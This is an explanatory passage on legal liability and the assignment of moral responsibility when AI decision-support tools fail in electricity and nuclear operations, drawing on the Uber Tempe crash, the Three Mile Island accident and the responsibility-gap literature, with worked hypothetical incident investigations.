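Compensation is mostly a matter of state law. In a negligence claim, the injured person must prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care, breached it and thereby caused her injury. Courts are particularly reluctant to find that an electricity company owes a duty to everyone a blackout harms. During New York's 1977 blackout, a 77-year-old tenant fell on the dark stairs of his apartment building. Although a jury in another case had found the electricity company, Consolidated Edison, grossly negligent, New York's highest court rejected the tenant's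 claim in 1985 because the landlord, not he, had the contract for electricity on the stairs. The judges feared that a wider duty would expose the company to limitless claims.

### Why nuclear law directs claims to the plant operator

Most countries with nuclear power make a plant's operator pay for a nuclear accident, whoever was at fault, which is called channelling. Under the Paris and Vienna conventions, which date from the 1960s, victims don't have to prove the operator was at fault, and they can't sue its suppliers. In return, national law can cap the amount the operator owes. The operator must also carry insurance.

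The United States reaches almost the same result differently. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, victims can sue a supplier, but the operator's insurance and an industry-wide fund pay the claim. Together these provide about $16 billion.

Channelling spares victims from having to work out whether a valve, a welder or a model caused the accident. It also lets insurers concentrate their cover on one company instead of insuring every supplier for the same disaster. Channelling made the industry possible, because suppliers in the 1950s refused to risk bankruptcy over a single component. The EU's new Product Liability Directive doesn't apply to nuclear accidents covered by the conventions.

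An AI vendor would therefore pay almost nothing in damages to the public, even for its worst possible error. Under the conventions, the operator can recover money only from a vendor whose contract expressly allows it or from an individual who intended the damage. A vendor that could save a million dollars by testing less thus has one less reason to do the tests.

A nuclear operator has strong reason to insist on tests of an AI system, since it would pay for an accident and lose the reactor. That incentive may not be enough if the operator can't judge the tests. A plant can inspect a pump more easily than a learned model, so channelling liability to the operator may work less well for AI than for conventional equipment. The operator could demand a contractual right to recover its losses from the vendor, at least up to the limit of the vendor's insurance.

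India's experience suggests that full supplier liability would be a poor alternative. A 2010 law let Indian operators recover money from suppliers of defective equipment. American and French reactor companies had built nothing there under that law by December 2025, when India replaced it and dropped the provision. Disputes over price and land also delayed those projects, but the suppliers objected to the liability rule throughout.

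Channelling covers only nuclear damage. If a wrong AI recommendation at a nuclear plant leads to an injury in the turbine hall without any release of radiation, the ordinary liability rules apply.

### One blackout, two legal systems

Suppose a grid company buys a new AI tool in 2028 that looks for faults on its lines and recommends what to disconnect. In 2029, the tool wrongly flags a reading from a new type of sensor as a dangerous fault. The operator has two minutes to decide and no second reading to check, so she disconnects the line as recommended. This cuts power to a factory, where a worker falls from a platform in the dark and breaks his hip. The factory also loses 2 million euros' worth of production.

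Under the EU AI Act, the tool is probably high-risk if the grid company is a critical entity, because it supports decisions about shutting down part of the grid. The vendor would argue that the tool only gives advice, like the outage warning in the Commission's examples. If the authorities disagree, they can ask why the operator could not check the recommendation. Depending on the answer, the vendor may have breached Article 14, the grid company may have breached Article 26, or both.

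In the United States, NERC could investigate whether the grid company broke a reliability standard. But the blackout would probably be too small to report to NERC, whose threshold for an uncontrolled loss of supply is 200 or 300 megawatts, depending on the company's size. The factory would have to report the worker's injury to the federal workplace safety agency within 24 hours if he was admitted to hospital. On either side of the Atlantic, criminal prosecution is unlikely without a death or clear recklessness.

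| Claim | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Worker against his employer | National accident insurance or employer's liability | Workers' compensation without proof of fault, but usually no lawsuit |
| Worker against the vendor | Liability without fault if the tool was defective | Negligence or product liability under state law |
| Worker against the grid company | Mostly national negligence law | Negligence, but some states recognise no duty |
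| Factory against the grid company | Contract and national rules | Supply terms that often exclude ordinary negligence |
| Grid company against the vendor | Contract and national law | Contract |

The worker has his best claim against the vendor in the EU. If a court awards him 200,000 euros, he can collect all of it from the vendor, even if the operator was careless and the factory's emergency lights were broken. In New York, he would have the same difficulty suing the grid company as the tenant on the stairs, since his employer holds the electricity contract. He could still sue the vendor, but it would probably argue that it owed no duty to a stranger in a factory.

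Who bears the factory's loss depends mainly on contracts. If the factory recovers the full 2 million euros from the grid company, and the vendor's contract limits its liability to one year's fee of 300,000 euros, the grid company bears 1.7 million. That limit does not affect the European worker's claim.

No court has applied the new European rules to such a case, because the Product Liability Directive doesn't cover products sold before December 2026 and the high-risk duties start a year later. It is unclear whether a wrong recommendation counts as a defect in software or merely as bad information. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a newspaper was not a defective product, although its health column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. A vendor that compared its tool to the newspaper would have a weak argument, because the directive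 expressly covers software and the tool's purpose is to produce recommendations.

American courts haven't settled whether software is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over a chatbot app to proceed, but the ruling was preliminary and concerned a consumer product, and courts in other states may rule differently.

A harder question in both systems is how often a tool may be wrong before it counts as defective. Suppose the fault detector is right 98 per cent of the time and experienced operators are right 95 per cent of the time. The vendor would say that the public can't expect more than the best available performance. The worker would reply that the tool should have recognised that the new sensor was outside its training data and warned the operator. The worker's argument seems better because it identifies a specific safeguard the vendor could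 have built. He would find it much harder to win if the tool had made an ordinary mistake, with no warning sign it could have been programmed to detect.

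## How is responsibility worked out after an incident?

A court can make a vendor pay for harm caused by a defective tool without deciding that anyone behaved badly. The company that used the tool still has to work out who, if anyone, should have prevented the harm. Some philosophers doubt that this question always has an answer when a machine has learned its own behaviour. People often answer it too quickly by blaming whoever was at the controls.

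### Can a learning machine leave nobody responsible?

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that sometimes no one can fairly be held responsible for what a machine does. He starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control. The user of an ordinary product knows what it will do and is responsible for the consequences of using it. If a man burns down his house with a candle, he is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.

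A machine that keeps learning while in use doesn't fit this arrangement. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, making him miss an important meeting. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this because the lift had changed its own settings since delivery. Such a lift learns by trial and error, so it has to make some mistakes. Matthias thinks it would be unjust to hold people responsible for actions they couldn't control, and unrealistic to give up such machines, which leaves what he calls a responsibility gap.

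The argument is weaker for a model that changes only when somebody retrains it and releases a new version, because a person can answer for that decision. Matthias also demands more control than people usually need to be responsible. He dismisses statistics because knowing that 97 per cent of lifts work well guarantees nothing about a particular lift. But engineers routinely answer for statistical risks. A grid company can't predict which of its 400 transformers will fail this year, but if it expects two failures, it can be held responsible for having no plan for them. Matthias concedes in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without properly disclosing the dangers.

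Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, look for responsibility in earlier decisions, which they call tracing. A drunk driver may be unable to control his car when he hits someone, but he is responsible because he chose to drink when he knew he would drive. Similarly, a pilot who has to defer to a collision avoidance system in an emergency should have checked beforehand what the system would let him do. If the designers made that check impossible, the responsibility shifts to them.

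Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven wrote mainly about autonomous weapons, but they apply their two conditions for human control to other systems too. First, the system must respond to what matters for the decision. They describe a program that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but was detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf photographs. Second, at least one person involved in designing or using the system must be able to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

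There may be no one who both understands the system and accepts responsibility for its use. Programmers might know a military system's limits but see its use as the commanders' business, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the system. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that this leaves a responsibility gap, but it comes from poor training and organisation, which people can correct before they use the system, whereas Matthias's gap comes from the machine's learning itself.

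Sometimes everyone takes proper care and an accident happens anyway. Matthias gives the example of a technician who steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm with a 20-minute radio delay and loses it in a hole. Nobody is to blame for the loss. An energy company could face a similar case with a well-tested model, but the company would still have to explain what happened, and the law might make it pay.

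### Blaming the nearest person

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes the opposite problem, in which people blame the wrong person. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish uses "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation.

Two weeks after the Three Mile Island accident, a front-page headline in the Los Angeles Times attributed it mainly to human error. The presidential commission found problems throughout the organisation, but also wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures". Elish argues that the operators made wrong decisions because the control room gave them wrong information.

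One account of the Air France 447 crash points to how regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the pilot then fails, that failure is the only malfunction under the rules. An energy company creates the same problem if its acceptance test for an AI tool assumes that the operator will correct the tool's errors.

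Operators don't always get the blame. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses while its display indicated that it had not delivered the dose. The technicians had no way of knowing, and the press blamed the computer. Elish notes that the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. She expects operators to be most likely to be blamed right after a highly publicised accident. A control room operator faces this risk during a blackout, because the public notices at once and nobody has investigated yet. Elish's evidence is a handful of famous accidents and the headlines about them, so it can't show how often operators are blamed.

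### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with a safety driver at the wheel to take over if necessary. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash.

The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design didn't allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Its label for her switched between vehicle, bicycle and other, and it disregarded her earlier movements at each change, so it couldn't predict her path. It detected the emergency with 1.2 seconds left, when avoiding her would have required harder braking than Uber allowed. Uber had also designed it not to brake hard just to soften a collision,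 and relied on the driver to brake in that case. The software waited another second before it sounded an alert.

The driver had been streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down six seconds before the impact and back up about one second before it. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause, and found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

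The NTSB also found that Uber's inadequate safety culture had contributed to the collision. The company had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. It had cameras facing its drivers but rarely checked how they behaved. It had also set Volvo's emergency braking to switch off whenever the Uber software was driving, because the two systems could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its braking avoided the collision in 17 and slowed the car to below 16 km/h in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but the result suggests that Uber gave up a valuable safeguard. The NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, called the collision "the last link of a long chain" of decisions by the organisation, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of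 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019).

Only the driver faced criminal charges. In March 2019, eight months before the NTSB adopted its report, an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber. A grand jury indicted the driver for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Uber reportedly settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash, according to FreightWaves' *Uber's "inadequate safety culture" contributed to fatal crash*.

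The crash is poor evidence for Matthias's responsibility gap. Nobody could have predicted exactly how the software would label Herzberg, but Uber expected it to make mistakes, so the company put a driver in the car. People at Uber had also decided how the software would brake and how many people would supervise it, and they could answer for those decisions.

The moral crumple zone fits better, but not perfectly. Elish records that Tempe's police chief soon said Uber was probably not at fault, and did not rule out charges against the driver. Yet the driver had full control over whether she watched television, and was responsible for that. She also took all the criminal blame for a death that other people's decisions had contributed to. If she had watched her phone on earlier trips too, a manager who checked the camera footage could have found out before anyone was hurt.

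### Preserving the evidence

The driver told investigators that she had put her personal phone in her purse and was attending to the tablet that displayed the car's status. According to the NTSB, the tablet's log showed that she had not touched it in the last 19 minutes. Video showed her looking towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone, for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving. Without those records, investigators might have had to rely on her account.

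An energy company should already be saving the inputs, version and output of its AI tools. After an incident, someone other than the system owner should quickly secure copies of:

- the model and its settings, before anyone updates or restarts it
- alarm logs, screen recordings and control room phone calls, before newer recordings replace them
- the release notes, test results and approvals for the current version and the previous one
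- rosters, handover notes and earlier complaints about the tool
- messages about budgets or deadlines that may have influenced decisions

Some of this evidence may not last long. Volvo's own recorders in the Uber car stored only 8 to 15 seconds of data. Investigators also need to check that the clocks in different systems agree. If one is two minutes fast, an operator may appear to have ignored a warning that hadn't yet reached her.

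Investigators then have to work out what each person could see at the time, which may differ from what the recordings show. In the video from the Uber car, Herzberg becomes visible only about two seconds before the impact. NTSB investigators went to the road at the same time of night and found that visibility was considerably better than in the video. A control room log can instead make a warning look more obvious than it was, because the warning may have been behind another window while the operator was on the phone. It is better to replay the incident on the real screens, with the other alarms sounding, and pause at each decision to ask what the operator knew by then.

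### Tracing the controls upward

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who co-wrote a well-known investigation of the Therac-25, developed a method called CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory). CAST treats an accident as a failure to keep a system within safe limits. A control is anything that helps to do this, such as a valve, an alarm, a staffing rule or a regulation. Investigators take five steps:

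1. They define the loss and the hazard behind it, and establish what happened.
2. They draw the control structure, which sets out who directs whom and what information comes back.
3. For each part of that structure, from the equipment up to the regulator, they ask what it was supposed to control, what it did and why that seemed sensible at the time.
4. They look for weaknesses that affect several parts, such as poor communication or a change that nobody reviewed.
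5. They recommend improvements and arrange for someone to check that these work.

In Tempe, an investigator using CAST would start with the car and the driver, then ask why Uber's managers thought one driver was enough and why they rarely checked the footage. They would also look above Uber to the state of Arizona, which let companies test such cars without first reviewing their safety plans. CAST makes it harder to stop at the driver, but investigators still have to judge how far up to go, and the method doesn't calculate how much blame each person deserves.

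### A forecast that was 3,000 megawatts too low

NERC uses a wrong load forecast as an example of an AI error. In a hypothetical case based on it, a grid company's model predicts that demand will peak at 40,000 megawatts on a January evening. The temperature falls to −14 °C and demand reaches 43,000 megawatts. Reserves cover 2,000 of the extra 3,000 megawatts. The control room operator cuts off customers using the other 1,000 to keep the grid stable.

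The vendor had retrained the model in the autumn on data without cold spells and said so on page six of a nine-page release note. The system owner approved the new version. The operator's screen showed the forecast without a warning.

The investigators run the previous version of the model on the same inputs, and it predicts 42,300 megawatts. The reserves could easily have covered the remaining 700 megawatts, so the incident would not have happened without the retraining. The investigators then establish what each person knew.

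| Person | What they knew | What they could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | The new training data contained no cold spells | Included cold days, added an on-screen warning or phoned the customer |
| System owner | The contents of the release note, if she read it all | Tested the new version on past cold days, or kept the old one until spring |
| Operations manager | Severe cold was coming | Asked whether the model had changed, or held more reserve |
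| Operator | The forecast, the weather and the available reserves | Very little by the time demand passed the forecast |

The owner bears the most responsibility because she had the warning in writing, months to act on it and the power to refuse the new version. Her decision seemed sensible at the time because the average error in her tests had fallen from 1.9 to 1.6 per cent. But she had tested the model on the previous winter, which was mild, and a company whose demand peaks in cold weather needs to know how a model performs on the coldest days.

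Unlike Boeing with the 737 MAX, the vendor disclosed the limitation, which reduces its responsibility. The vendor is still partly responsible because it knew the customer would use the model in winter and could have put the warning on page one.

The manager had set the reserve at 2,000 megawatts because forecasts from the old version of the model had never been more than 1,800 megawatts too low. Nobody told him that the company had replaced that version. He could have asked, but the more useful finding is that the company had no rule requiring anyone to tell him. The investigators would then look at higher levels of control and ask why the board had approved a process in which one person could change the model and another could set the reserve without the two talking.

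The operator noticed at 4 p.m. that demand was rising faster than the forecast. The peak came at 5.30, but the idle power stations needed six hours to start. No evening had been this cold since she joined the company, so she had little reason to doubt the forecast that morning. She may have prevented a much larger blackout by cutting off some customers, which FirstEnergy's operators failed to do in 2003. But she gave the order, so she is the most likely to become the moral crumple zone.

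There is no responsibility gap here, because the release note gave the owner the means to understand the model's limits. Nobody could have predicted the exact forecast, but anyone who read the note could have predicted that the model might fail in severe cold. The case comes close to the gap that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe, since the vendor understood the limits but left the model's use to the customer, while the owner accepted responsibility but overestimated the model. If the vendor had said nothing and the owner had no other way to find out, most of the responsibility would move to the vendor.

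### If the operator had dismissed a warning

Suppose instead that at 10 a.m. the operator saw a warning on her screen that the evening would be colder than anything in the model's training data, and she dismissed it. In this case her decision affected the outcome, because the idle power stations still had time to start and another 1,000 megawatts would have prevented the cuts.

Her share of the responsibility depends on what the warning meant to her. If it was the first that winter, and the procedure told her to call the duty engineer, she ignored a clear instruction and bears a substantial share. If a badly chosen threshold had triggered the same warning on 40 milder days, and the forecast had been good each time, most of her colleagues would probably have dismissed it too. The investigators can check this with the substitution test. They should also check what "dismissed" means in the log,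 because it may only mean that she closed a window containing five messages.

The vendor is less responsible because it built a warning into the tool, unless it also chose the bad threshold. The manager is more responsible if he gave operators a warning but no permission to buy extra generation when they saw it. The owner's responsibility hardly changes, because she approved a model for winter without testing it on cold days. The operator's mistake doesn't cancel hers, since responsibility isn't a fixed amount to be divided among the people involved.

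The safety recommendations hardly change either. The company should test every new version on cold days, tell the operations manager when the model changes, and increase the reserve automatically when the weather is outside the range of the training data. Disciplining the operator alone would leave another operator with the same model on the next very cold evening.

### Separate inquiries for safety and discipline

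The company may have good reason to discipline someone, but it should handle discipline separately from the safety inquiry. Only the operator who dismissed a warning can explain why she did so. If she expects her managers to use her answer against her, she may claim that she never saw the warning, and the company could spend months fixing a display that worked.

The two inquiries also need different standards of proof. The company should change the display if there is a 30 per cent chance that another window hid the warning, but it needs stronger evidence than that to punish the operator for lying.

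The NTSB maintains a similar separation. It doesn't assign blame, and US law bars the use of its reports in civil suits for damages. But the separation isn't complete, since the NTSB examined phone records that the Tempe police had obtained for their own investigation. An energy company could likewise let its safety and disciplinary inquiries use the same logs and recordings, while keeping safety interviews out of the disciplinary file. It should warn staff that a court or regulator may be able to force it to hand over those interviews.

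Anyone responsible for the tool's budget should stay out of both inquiries, not just the disciplinary one. During the inquiries, the company can tell the public how many customers lost power and for how long, but it should avoid naming a cause. If it mentions "operator error" on the first day, many people will remember that even if the investigators later find otherwise.

Separating the inquiries can also protect managers unfairly. If the safety report criticises "the organisation" while the disciplinary inquiry covers only the control room, the operator may be the only person to face consequences. The disciplinary inquiry should therefore apply the same just culture tests to the owner who approved the model and the manager who set the reserve.
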